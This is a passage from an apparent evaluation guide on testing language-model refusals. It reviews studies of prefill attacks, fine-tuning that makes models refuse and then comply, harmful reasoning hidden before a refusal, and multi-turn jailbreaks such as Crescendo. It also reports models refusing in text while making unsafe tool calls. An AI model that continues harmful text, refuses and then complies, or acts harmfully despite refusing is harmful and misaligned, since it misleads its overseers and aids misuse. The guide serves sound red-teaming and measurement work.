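The judge should see the request and the continuation but not the opening. A 500-token opening cut from a harmful answer is already harmful, so a judge that sees it may mark the answer as harmful even if the model refused at once. Struppek and colleagues hid the openings from both of their judges for this reason. But a continuation that starts mid-sentence can be hard to understand alone, so a tester should read a sample of the judgments.

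Zhang and colleagues searched the continuations for stock refusal phrases, which is fast and fits their question of whether the model refuses. But this method counts a model as failing when it steers the answer towards something harmless without using one of those phrases. Phrase matching overstates harm in first-turn refusal tests for the same reason.

Model judges can measure harm more directly. Struppek and colleagues used two. One scores how much an answer helps with the harmful request, from 0 to 5, and the other only labels answers harmful or not. They counted an answer only if the first judge gave it at least a 4 and the second labeled it harmful.

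Requiring both judges to agree lowered the rate a lot for some models. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best-opening rate was 91.1% according to the first judge, 98.3% according to the second and 55.3% when both had to agree on the same answer. The judges may have disagreed about individual answers less often than this gap suggests. Each single-judge rate uses the best type of opening for that judge, and any of five tries can count, so the two judges could reach their high rates on different answers. A "best" rate magnifies small differences between judges in a way that an average would not.

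The researchers inspected some judgments by hand and found a few errors in each direction, but these did not appear to change the overall trends. They did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct.

### Plot refusal against depth

The curve has depth on the horizontal axis and refusal on the vertical axis, with a margin of error at each point. A logarithmic scale is convenient for depths above zero.

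Zhang and colleagues plotted such curves for released models from several families on AdvBench, another common set of harmful requests. The models refused nearly 100% of the time with no prefill, but refusal fell below 10% with 25 prefilled tokens, including for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens.

They also tested models that had learned from recovery examples. The table gives refusal rates for Google's Gemma-2-9b-it after 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

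| Request set | As released | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% |

Averaged more widely, refusal after recovery training was around 40% at this depth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training merely moves the point of failure deeper and starts an arms race between attackers and developers. The curve does keep falling with depth, which partly supports their conclusion. But they say the training only covered interruptions within roughly the first hundred tokens. A model that still recovers about half the time at 500 tokens has learned something that carries over to longer openings, though not reliably.

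The depth at which the refusal rate drops below half is a convenient summary of a curve. It depends less on the tester's choice of depths than the refusal rate at any single depth does. On AdvBench, it was under 25 tokens for the released open models, under 100 for Claude Sonnet 4 and more than 500 for the recovery-trained Gemma model.

A steep early fall from a high starting point is the typical sign of shallow safety training. If the curve is low at zero, the model mostly complies without a prefill, and the rest of the curve adds little information. A curve that stays high could mean that the safety training is deep or that the openings were too weak to test it.

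The curve can also reveal damage done after safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma model on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions. After only 50 training steps, its refusal rate at 100 tokens had dropped from 90% to 10%. Anyone who measured only the fine-tuned model would have seen an ordinary shallow curve.

A model with a low curve may still recognize harmful text. In another experiment, the same researchers paused the model partway through a harmful answer and inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn, as if it were about to start a new reply. After this, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even 500 tokens into the answer, and the released Gemma model refused between 79.2% and 93.6% of the time, depending on the request set. A simple classifier that read the open models' internal activations at the same marker detected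 nearly all harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. So the models still had the information needed to refuse, but they did not use it in ordinary continuation. This makes the weakness look more fixable than the curve alone suggests, at least for a company that controls how its model runs.

### Measuring 50 models without a depth curve

Struppek and colleagues did not vary depth systematically and left the effect of prefill length for future work. Their study is still useful because it covers 50 open-weight models from six developers and includes a control that most tests of this kind lack.

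Each model answered every request 115 times with an opening and 115 times without one, which gives 20,585 answers per model in each condition on ClearHarm. The researchers divided the answers without an opening into 23 groups of five and reported the best group, so that the control had as many chances to benefit from luck as the 23 types of opening.

Most of the six large models in the main comparison refused fairly reliably without an opening. DeepSeek-R1 was the weakest, giving at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests when each was tried 115 times. The best single type of opening succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests for all but one model. When success with any opening counted, the rate approached 100% for nearly all the models and was 75% for the most resistant.

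The researchers also compared the quality of the harmful answers with that of answers from versions of three models whose safety training other people had removed. Given the same requests without openings, these versions responded harmfully 78.2%, 91.6% and 98.3% of the time, roughly the rates that the full set of openings had achieved against the intact models. Since none of these versions reached 100%, a rate somewhat below 100% doesn't by itself show that safety training is having an effect.

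Larger models did not do better in general. The researchers tested seven Qwen3 models of different sizes with the openings in the same place:

| Qwen3 model (billions of parameters) | Any of 115 tries, no opening | Any of 115 openings | Best type of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 74.9% | 91.6% | 81.6% |
| 1.7 | 60.3% | 93.3% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 92.2% | 74.3% |
| 8 | 41.9% | 95.0% | 68.7% |
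| 14 | 40.2% | 96.1% | 55.3% |
| 30 | 23.5% | 89.9% | 53.1% |
| 32 | 65.9% | 97.8% | 81.6% |

Struppek and colleagues base their conclusion about size on the any-opening rate, which is so close to its ceiling that it could hardly show any benefit from size. The best-opening rate has more room to vary, and it falls from 81.6% to 53.1% as the models grow from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. But the rate for the 32-billion model is 81.6% again. The researchers suggest that the 30-billion model may differ because it uses a different architecture, which activates only part of the network for each token. In a later Qwen series, larger models were more vulnerable. The safest reading is that a buyer or regulator can't infer resistance to prefilling from a model's size.

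The table also shows why the control matters. The smallest model and the 30-billion-parameter model have nearly the same any-opening rate. But even without a prefilled opening, the smallest gave harmful answers to three quarters of the requests when asked enough times, so the openings added only 17 points, compared with 66 for the 30-billion-parameter model. Only the 66-point increase provides much evidence about what safety training does after the first few tokens.

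For one reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it replies, the any-opening rate ranged from 25% to at least 99% depending on where the researchers placed the opening. A low rate from a single placement is therefore not evidence that a reasoning model is robust, and a report should always state the placement.

### How the probe misleads

Weak openings make a model look safer than it is. The generic agreement above produced harmful answers only about 20% of the time on average, so a tester who used nothing else might have concluded that the safety training was fairly deep. The most effective type of opening produced nearly four times as many harmful answers from the same models. A tester can check for weak openings by running the same set on a model known to have shallow safety training, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. If that model's refusal rate also stays high, the openings are too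 weak. Even a good set gives only a lower limit on vulnerability, because Struppek and colleagues got still higher rates of harmful answers with openings tailored to a particular model.

**Unequal numbers of tries** have the opposite effect. If each try has an independent chance p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 2% for one try, about 10% for five and about 90% for 115. Comparing one plain request with the best of 115 openings could therefore show a huge difference even if the openings had no effect. Real tries are not fully independent, since some requests are easier than others, but the effect of extra tries is still large enough that both conditions need the same number of tries.

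**Incoherent text** can make a judge miss harmful content or flag nonsense as harmful. Some openings deliberately scramble their wording, and the model may continue in the same form. Struppek and colleagues cleaned up such outputs automatically before judging them, and the types of opening that disrupted the text most were among the least effective anyway.

An answer can also be fluent and look harmful but be wrong because the opening disrupted the model's reasoning. To test for this, the same researchers put openings before answers to mathematics problems with known solutions. One model normally solved 96.2% of the problems, and almost every type of opening cut its score by 10 to 54 percentage points. Most openings made little or no difference to two other models' scores. A tester who sees a drop like the first model's should suspect that some of the harmful answers would be useless in practice.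 Requests that only call for factual knowledge may suffer less than mathematics.

A newer problem is that the model may treat prefilled text as foreign, which affects how to interpret a refusal. Wang and colleagues asked models harmless either-or questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text into the model's turn that argued for the other option and checked whether the model returned to its usual answer. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 did so 48.6% of the time.

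In all eight models analysed, prefilled text that went against the model's own preference led to far more reversals than text that agreed with it. Safety training can't explain this, because there was nothing harmful to refuse. A model that turns back from a harmful opening may likewise be returning to what it normally says rather than responding to the harm.

Claude Opus 4.5 could also sometimes tell that the text was not its own. When asked, it identified 9% to 35% of the inserted passages that opposed its preferences, depending on the insertion method, and it never misidentified its own text as inserted. But when the researchers supplied about the first 25 words of the visible answer, the model flagged the text yet followed it anyway in 28% of cases, and turned back without flagging it in 12%.

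The reason for a refusal hardly matters to a company that only wants to know whether prefilling works as an attack. It matters more if the probe is meant to stand in for other attacks. When a jailbreak gets a model to start a harmful answer itself, there is no foreign text to detect, so a model could do well on a prefill probe and still continue harmful answers of its own. A tester can get some idea of the size of this effect by also running a harmless version of the probe, as Wang and colleagues did, and seeing how often the model abandons the prefilled answer.

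The testing software can also reveal that the model did not write the text attributed to it. In another experiment, with long transcripts, Wang and colleagues found that their evaluation framework had added hidden formatting tags to some of the assistant messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason for thinking the messages were not its own, and removing them changed the results substantially. The tags were visible only in the raw requests, so testers should check those requests before trusting a curve.

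### Which hosted models still accept a prefill

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer decides whether users can prefill its responses, and Anthropic has reversed its policy on this. Its earlier guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, recommended prefilling to skip preambles, enforce output formats and keep a character consistent in role play. Even then, prefilling did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before replying, so a depth curve from that period describes Claude with extended thinking off.

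Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject prefills. Of the models still listed in Anthropic's API reference page, *Create a Message*, only Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 accept them. The page gives end-of-life dates of 30 November 2026 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22 January 2027 for Opus 4.5. It gives none for Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic launched its successor, Haiku 5.5, in October 2026 and warned developers that prefills in code written for the older model could now cause an error.

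The one exception is that when a Claude model refuses partway through a reply, the API can issue a token that lets another model continue from the partial text, even if that model otherwise rejects prefills. According to Anthropic, the text has to be what the first model wrote before refusing. Testers can't insert their own opening, so they can't use the token to run a grid of depths.

The API also still accepts complete earlier replies written by the caller. In one of their three methods, Wang and colleagues added a finished reply that took the opposite position, then asked the model for a final answer. This method tests whether a model sticks to something it appears to have said before. It doesn't test whether the model can stop in the middle of a harmful answer, so the result doesn't belong on a depth curve.

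Software between the tester and the model can turn a prefilled opening into a finished earlier reply without warning. When a conversation ends with an assistant message and the model doesn't support prefill, Agno automatically adds a user message so that the request goes through. In a prefill probe, any refusal that follows is then a refusal at the start of a new answer. A tester who didn't know this could record an excellent curve for a model that never had to continue the opening. The simplest precaution is to start with a harmless opening that stops in the middle of a word or sentence, and check that the model continues from exactly that point.

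Prefill remains available elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted inserted text through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers, and Struppek and colleagues note that several providers support prefill in their APIs. Availability can change with each new version, as it did at Anthropic, so testers need to check each model.

Developers can still use prefills internally after ending customer access to them. Wang and colleagues cite 2026 evaluations by Anthropic and OpenAI as examples that rely on prefilled text. They recommend that developers measure how well a model recognizes such text before releasing the model, and that they report how often it notices an insertion separately from how often it changes course. Outsiders without special access can't draw a depth curve for Claude models from 4.6 onwards, so they depend on Anthropic to publish one.

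## Testing what a model does after it has refused

An after-refusal probe reverses the prefill probe: the answer begins with a refusal, and the tester reads on for harmful content.

### Why a refusal need not settle the rest

After a refusal, the model still generates every later token, including the one that ends the answer. It usually gives a brief explanation and stops. Base models already do this, though not reliably. Later training can weaken this tendency without making the model refuse much less often.

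The bookshop assistant might decline to name the culprit, offer to discuss the novel's themes instead, and then reveal the name three paragraphs later. This is more likely in longer answers. If each token after a refusal had an independent 0.5% chance of starting harmful content, about 10% of answers would contain some within 20 tokens and about 63% within 200.

### Running the probe

The simplest version of this test needs only chat access. The tester sends each request and lets the model answer in full. They then record separately whether the answer opens with a refusal and whether any part of it is harmful, so the same answer can count as both a refusal and harmful.

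Testing only the refusals a model produces on its own works badly if the model rarely refuses, because there are too few cases. If 11 of 300 answers open with a refusal and nine of those turn harmful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 95%. The tester can get 300 cases by supplying the refusal at the start of every answer, but this requires prefill access, and the tester must choose the openings and depths as carefully as in a prefill probe.

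The model needs room to finish. The 50-token wait of some prefill probes would cut many answers off before anything harmful could appear.

The judge should assess the whole output, including any visible reasoning and tool calls. A polite refusal at the start may make a judge too lenient about what follows. Evaluators can check for this by judging each answer twice, once complete and once with the refusal removed, and reading the cases where the verdicts differ.

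To vary the length of the supplied refusal, the tester can take refusals that the intact model wrote for the same requests and cut them after, say, 5, 10, 25 and 50 tokens. If harm disappears after a few more tokens of refusal, the model can still finish a refusal once it is well under way. If harm stays common at every length, refusing no longer leads to stopping. At least one opening should be a finished refusal, because a cut in mid-sentence partly tests whether the model can complete the sentence. (If the user asks again after the refusal, that is a new turn and a matter for multi-turn probes.)

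### Splitting the harmful-response rate in two

Every harmful answer either opens with a refusal or doesn't. Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *No, of Course I Can!*, used this to split the harmful-response rate into two parts:

P(harmful) = P(harmful | refusal) × P(refusal) + P(harmful | no refusal) × P(no refusal)

Here "refusal" means that the answer opens with one, and all the probabilities are for harmful requests.

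The researchers measured each term for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and for four versions they had fine-tuned for one pass on 5,000 examples. They used a 300-request version of HEx-PHI, with a GPT model as the judge. To find P(refusal), they let the model write its own opening. For the other two terms, they supplied a few words of either refusal or agreement and let the model finish. The weighted sum in the table below applies the formula to the three columns before it.

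| Fine-tuning | Refuses at first | Harmful after supplied refusal | Harmful after supplied agreement | Weighted sum | Harmful, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 90.67% | 3.67% | 87% | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmful examples | 3.7% | 78% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 96% |
| Training towards agreeable openings | 13% | 3% | 86.3% | 75.5% | 56% |
| Training towards an obedient identity | 17.3% | 5% | 87.3% | 73.1% | 73% |
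| Training that separates refusing from stopping | 85.67% | 65% | 87.3% | 68.2% | 56% |

The model in the last row initially refuses only 15 fewer requests out of 300 than the intact model, but it gives harmful answers 56% of the time, compared with 8.7%. The rate of harm after a refusal rose from 3.67% to 65%. A tester who looked only at how the responses open would see a slightly less cautious model.

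The two models trained towards agreement or obedience seldom refuse, but when given the start of a refusal, they finish it about as reliably as the intact model does. The damage is mostly in the opening of their responses, where Qi, Panda and colleagues would expect it. Training on harmful examples damages both the opening and what follows.

The fourth column changes little except after training on harmful examples. Even the intact model gives harmful answers in 87% of cases when it doesn't open with a refusal, so a prefill probe using this opening can show little further damage.

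### What happens when someone else writes the refusal

Kazdan and colleagues also tested a defence that works much like an after-refusal probe. The intact model writes the first several tokens of each answer, usually a refusal, and the fine-tuned model continues from there. The table compares this defence with an output filter (Llama Guard) and the constraint on the first five tokens that Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed. All figures are harmful-response rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

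| Fine-tuning | No defence | Intact model writes the opening | Output filter | First five tokens constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 96% | 72% | 82% | not reported |
| Ordinary instruction data | 47% | 13.6% | 25.3% | 6% |
| Towards agreeable openings | 56% | 10% | 19% | 24% |
| Towards an obedient identity | 73% | 14% | 11% | 7% |
| Separating refusing from stopping | 56% | 48% | 47% | 59% |

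The last column shows how much harm a model could still learn at later positions, which the original tests of the constraint did not establish. Although the constraint held its opening in place, the model in the last row still learned to give harmful answers 59% of the time.

The weakness extends beyond small open models. With 1,000 training examples, costing about $85 for GPT-4o, the same kind of training raised the harmful-response rate from 8.6% to 57% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 1.3% to 72% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The other types of fine-tuning left GPT-4o below its original rate, possibly because OpenAI moderates fine-tuned models more strictly. OpenAI paid the researchers a $2,000 bounty, and both companies confirmed that they understood the vulnerability. Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) report the same 57% and 72% rates in the version published at the ICLR conference. Both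 models are old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current fine-tuning services would let through.

### Why the weighted sum can miss

If all the terms came from the same answers, the weighted sum would equal the measured rate exactly. For the obedient-identity model it does:

0.05 × 0.173 + 0.873 × 0.827 = 0.731, against 73% measured

For the model that has learned to refuse without stopping, it doesn't:

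0.65 × 0.8567 + 0.873 × 0.1433 = 0.682, against 56% measured

The gap is wider for the model trained towards agreeable openings, at 75.5% against 56%. With 300 requests, the margin of error on a rate of 56% is about 6 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either gap.

For the model trained towards agreeable openings, the measured total implies that at most 64% of its own non-refusing answers were harmful, compared with 86.3% of its answers after a supplied agreement. The supplied openings are the most likely reason for the difference. When a model writes its own opening, it refuses some requests, and those it doesn't refuse may be the ones it can answer fairly harmlessly. A supplied agreement makes it start by agreeing to all 300 requests, including the worst. A model's own non-refusing answer may also begin with a question, a warning or a change of subject, which leaves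 more room for a harmless answer than an agreement does.

Wording matters for refusals too. When the intact model wrote the openings, the last model in the table gave harmful answers 48% of the time. If the intact model refused at its usual rate of 90.67%, between 43% and 53% of its refusals must have been followed by harmful answers, compared with 65% for the stock refusal. The rate measured with one supplied phrase can therefore differ by 10 points or more from the rate after a differently worded refusal.

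The main finding still holds despite this. The last model opened 257 of its 300 answers with a refusal, and a harmful-response rate of 56% means that 168 answers were harmful. If both counts describe the same answers, at least 125 (257 + 168 − 300) opened with a refusal and were still harmful. That calculation uses no supplied openings. It also suggests that reports on a probe should take the overall harmful-response rate from answers the model wrote unaided, and use supplied openings to find where in the answer the damage lies.

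### Damaged models do not all finish refusals alike

An earlier experiment, reported in *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), points to a different pattern of damage. The paper divides the handling of a harmful request into three stages: recognising the harm, opening with a refusal, and completing the refusal without unsafe content. The researchers damaged one version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with 10 harmful examples and another with 10 examples that gave the model an obedient identity. GPT-4 rated both versions' answers about 4.5 out of 5 for harm on average, and about 75% of answers got the top score. A first-turn refusal test would therefore have scored the two versions as equally bad.

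To test the third stage, the researchers had the intact model write five refusals to each request. They cut these refusals to various lengths and had the damaged models continue from them. They then divided the number of unsafe answers that followed a supplied refusal by the number given without one. A ratio of 100% would mean that the refusal made no difference.

Even with 50 tokens of refusal in place, the ratio stayed around 50%. The obedient-identity model generally did worse than the one trained on harmful examples. Adding Llama 2's standard safety instructions to the conversation helped both models only a little.

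In an internal test of the first stage, however, the obedient-identity model still distinguished harmful from harmless requests about as clearly as the intact model. That distinction was much weaker in the upper layers of the model trained on harmful examples. The obedient-identity model was therefore better than the other altered model at recognising harm but worse at completing a refusal, so a test of recognition couldn't have replaced an after-refusal probe.

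Kazdan's group found the reverse order. Dividing their rates the same way gives about 7% for the obedient-identity model and 81% for the one trained on harmful examples. The two studies used different generations of Llama, different judges and very different amounts of training (10 examples repeated five times, against 5,000 examples seen once). Leong and colleagues also supplied refusals written for each request instead of a single stock phrase. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which ones matter. Evidently, the kind of fine-tuning a model has had is not enough to predict how it will finish a refusal.

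### Why keyword scoring passes these answers

When a model refuses and then helps, phrase matching understates harm rather than overstating it. A tester who scored the last model in Kazdan's table only by how its answers began would have found a harmful-response rate of 14.3%, up from 9.3% for the intact model, and might have attributed the difference to noise.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of attacks that sample many answers to the same request, shows the problem in a Qwen model that nobody had trained to behave this way. In 31% of the successful attacks, the model opened with a refusal and then completed the task. The study's refusal check searches the first 400 characters of each answer, so counting successes with it would have missed these attacks.

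Searching the whole answer for refusal phrases doesn't help, because one apology can make several pages of harmful text count as a refusal. The main scoring method in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) works this way, treating an answer as a refusal if any of 30 phrases appears anywhere in it. The method is free and instant, which explains its appeal for a study with about 215,000 answers to score. The study also reports results from a model judge.

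Counting harmful words can be even worse than counting refusal phrases. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports that a proper refusal got 30 points on its keyword-based harm score for mentioning harm and illegality, while a dangerous answer that avoided the listed words would get none. The score could therefore fall when an attack turned refusals into harmful answers.

Model judges do better, but an initial refusal can also lead them to miss harmful content. The two fine-tuned Llama models each had a harmful-response rate of 56%. Llama Guard lowered the rate to 19% for the model trained towards agreeable openings, but only to 47% for the one trained to refuse and then answer anyway. Kazdan and colleagues think the initial refusal caused the filter to miss harmful answers. That can't fully explain the results, because the pattern was reversed on a Mistral model. There, the filter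 cut the rate from 66% to 37% when answers began with refusals, but only from 79% to 74% after training towards agreeable openings.

Explicit instructions to the judge may help. The judging rules in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) require the judge to assess every part of an answer, including anything added after a refusal, and state that a refusal in one part doesn't cancel harm in another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, treats refusal as an intermediate finding, and its evaluator checks first for a substantive refusal. Unless the answer is a clear refusal, the evaluator then scores separately whether it endorses the harmful aim and whether it supplies usable information, so an answer that discourages a crime can still fail for explaining how to commit it.

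### Harmful reasoning before a final refusal

Reasoning models can also do the reverse, producing harmful content in their reasoning and then refusing in the final answer. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two forms of this in DeepSeek-R1. In some cases, the model worked out techniques that would help with the request, identified the safety problem only at the end of its reasoning, and refused. In others, it identified the problem early and reasoned about a safer version of the task instead. The second form is less serious because the information doesn't directly serve the original request.

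In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek and colleagues prefilled the start of the models' reasoning. When attacks succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models, nearly all the harmful content typically appeared in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal. The researchers counted these outputs as harmful after reading successful cases and finding that the reasoning was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code.

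Scoring the whole output, including the reasoning, is the right choice for an open-weight model, since anyone who runs it can read everything it writes. If a developer hides the reasoning from users, the final answer matters more. It is safest to report two rates, one for the whole output and one for the final answer alone.

Without prefilling, models seem to rarely give a safe answer after harmful reasoning. *ReasoningShield* (2025) finds that unsafe reasoning usually leads to an unsafe answer. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports a rank correlation of about 0.92 between the density of risky content in the reasoning and the risk level of the answer.

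A model can also reason toward refusal and then comply. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a simple classifier to read a refusal signal from the internal states of reasoning models. In models with poor safety results, the signal dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer, while models with better results showed little or no drop. A tester who read only the reasoning could therefore expect a refusal from a model that was about to comply.

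Reasoning is harder than final answers for automatic judges to assess because it is longer and includes false starts and contradictions that can hide unsafe content. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models (models trained to detect unsafe text). Fourteen of them did best on requests, less well on final answers and worst on reasoning. One 8-billion-parameter guard model had F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms, of 88.3% on requests, 86.1% on answers and 84.3% on reasoning. The drop of about two points between answers and reasoning is small enough that reasoning is still worth judging automatically, but it is a reason to check more of those judgments by hand.

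### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model connected to tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, can refuse in its text and still make the harmful tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found this in open-weight models given plain harmful requests, and earlier work had found it in leading commercial models. The researchers then trained models on written refusals to see whether this would also stop the harmful tool calls. For three combinations of model and training method, there was some evidence that the harmful calls stopped while harmless ones continued. Two other models stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests.

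Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured a related gap by giving five models the same harmful requests with and without tools. The requests covered finance, healthcare, education and law. A program checked each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or skipping a required authorisation. Of the requests that a model had refused in plain chat, the share that led to an unsafe tool call was:

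| Model | Unsafe tool call after a refusal in chat |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 9.8% |

These figures compare separate conversations, so they don't show how often a model refused and acted in the same answer. The requests also differed a little in wording, because the versions with tools named the tools to use. A low figure can also mean that a model seldom uses tools. Command R, for example, made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

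Gupta and colleagues didn't count a response that contained only a tool call as a refusal. Tests of what a model with tools does after it has refused should follow the same rule. They should also record the text and the tool call separately, because a judge that sees only the text would count a response as a refusal even if the model apologised and then made the requested transfer.

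## Testing refusal over several turns

A multi-turn probe tests a whole conversation instead of a single answer. The tester sends a message, the model replies, and both stay in the context for the next exchange. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing such tests, write the reply at turn t as

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

where M is the model, q_t is the tester's latest message and H_{t−1} is the conversation up to that point. A first-turn refusal test is the case in which the history is empty and the first message is the harmful request.

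The probe involves many choices, and the same model can look weak or strong depending on them.

### Fixed scripts and adaptive testers

With a fixed script, the tester writes every message in advance. For the bookshop assistant, the script might ask about the setting, then the characters, then the clues, then the culprit. Every version of the model gets the same messages, which makes the test easy to repeat. But the messages may not fit the replies. If the assistant declines to discuss the clues, the next message may refer to something it never said.

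*Automating Deception* (2025) used a fixed pattern of five escalating turns and found large differences between models, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly immune. Such near immunity could mean that the model is robust or that this particular pattern doesn't work well on it.

Scripts also go out of date. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reused scripted tests from 2024 in which a user insists that the model's correct answer is wrong. The scripts made a Mistral model give in 20.6% of the time, but four Llama and Qwen models gave in at most 1.4% of the time. A small tester model trained by trial and error against each of those four still made them give in 18% to 52% of the time.

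An adaptive tester, whether a person or another model, reads each reply before writing the next message. Adapting in this way finds more failures, but the conversations vary, so a difference in results between two versions of the model being tested may come from the tester. To limit this, the evaluator should keep the tester model, its instructions and its sampling settings fixed, and run several conversations for each request.

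The model used as the tester can also fail. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, and therefore trained a Llama model to write them. Even that model declined to write three of its messages, all in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and during development such testers sometimes drifted from their goal. Turns lost to refusal or drift make the tested model look safer, so a report should count them.

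One compromise is to run an adaptive tester, save its messages, and replay them to both versions of the model. But messages developed against the old version are tailored to it, so the new version will tend to look better than it is. A fair comparison requires running the tester separately against each version, then replaying both sets of messages to both versions.

### What stays in the conversation

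A model's earlier replies normally stay in its context, so two versions of a model that receive the same messages soon have different contexts. A tester with API access can keep the contexts identical by inserting the same prewritten replies for both versions. But the model may treat these replies as text it didn't write, as Wang and colleagues found with other inserted text. The test also no longer shows whether the model would have made the early concessions itself.

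After a refusal, the tester can repeat the request, reword it, move on, or roll the conversation back to an earlier turn so that the refusal disappears from the context. *PsychoPass* (2026) allows up to eight turns and two rollbacks. Results for old and new versions of a model are comparable only if both are tested under the same rules. Rollbacks and retries produce replies that do not appear in the final conversation, so a report should give the total number of replies as well as the number of turns.

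### When a conversation counts as a failure

There are three common ways to decide:

- A conversation fails if any reply is harmful. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, count a conversation as safe only if every turn is.
- A conversation fails if its last reply is harmful. Ma and colleagues judge only the final reply, with the earlier conversation in view.
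- A conversation fails if the replies add up to something harmful. The bookshop assistant might reveal in separate replies who had no alibi, who had the key and who stood to inherit, without ever naming the culprit.

The any-turn rate, which is the share of conversations in which the model fails to refuse at least once, can't fall as conversations get longer. The last-turn rate counts only failures on the final turn, so it can fall if the model goes back to refusing. The two rates aren't comparable with each other, and neither is comparable across tests with different maximum lengths.

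A judge that sees one reply at a time will miss harm that builds up over several, while one that sees the whole conversation may be too harsh on a harmless reply at the end of a hostile exchange. Salmani and Lewis (2026) acknowledge this second risk in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. It is best to save a score for each reply and a separate one for the whole conversation, so that later versions can be compared on either.

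*PsychoPass* ends a conversation as soon as the judge's score passes a threshold, so successful attacks are short and unsuccessful ones run to the limit. A conversation's length therefore can't be used to identify what caused a failure. The requests remaining at turn eight are also the ones the model resists best, so the failure rate per turn could fall even if the model were weakening. A tester who wants to measure weakening should let every conversation run to the same length.

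### How much the budget and the judge change the result

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues ran five published multi-turn methods on the same 159 harmful requests. Under the original settings, each method could use up to 50 exchanges and its own judge. Under the limited settings, it had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The researchers also recalculated the rates so that an answer counted only if three different judges agreed. These are the harmful-response rates for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025:

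| Method | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

The same model could therefore have a rate of 81% or 11% under a single method. The stricter judging removed most of Foot-In-The-Door's apparent success, while the smaller budget reduced ActorBreaker's more than the stricter judging did. A developer who changed either setting between tests of two model versions could easily mistake the effect for a change in the model.

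The researchers also warn that results for commercial models may reflect the filters and monitoring around a model as well as the model's own behaviour. A multi-turn test run through a public interface tests the whole system, so a good score is weaker evidence about safety training than the same score from a model running on its own.

### The first studies

In *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described a method of gradual escalation that they named Crescendo. The conversation starts with a harmless question on a related topic, and each later message builds on the model's last reply. The user may hardly mention the real aim, which helps the method get past defences that mainly examine the user's messages. The paper compares this escalation to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request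 become more likely to agree to a larger one. According to Salmani and Lewis, the automated version succeeds on most tasks in fewer than five turns.

Later that year, for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced human testers to try 240 HarmBench requests against four defences built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The testers had only a chat window and could not prefill the model's replies. Each had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. Another person and a model judge had to confirm each success.

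On the three open defences, the human testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. On the fourth defence, a closed system called CYGNET, they succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported 0% for the automated attacks they tried. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than one of the open defences, but the human testers broke it more often, so a ranking from automated tests would have misled a buyer.

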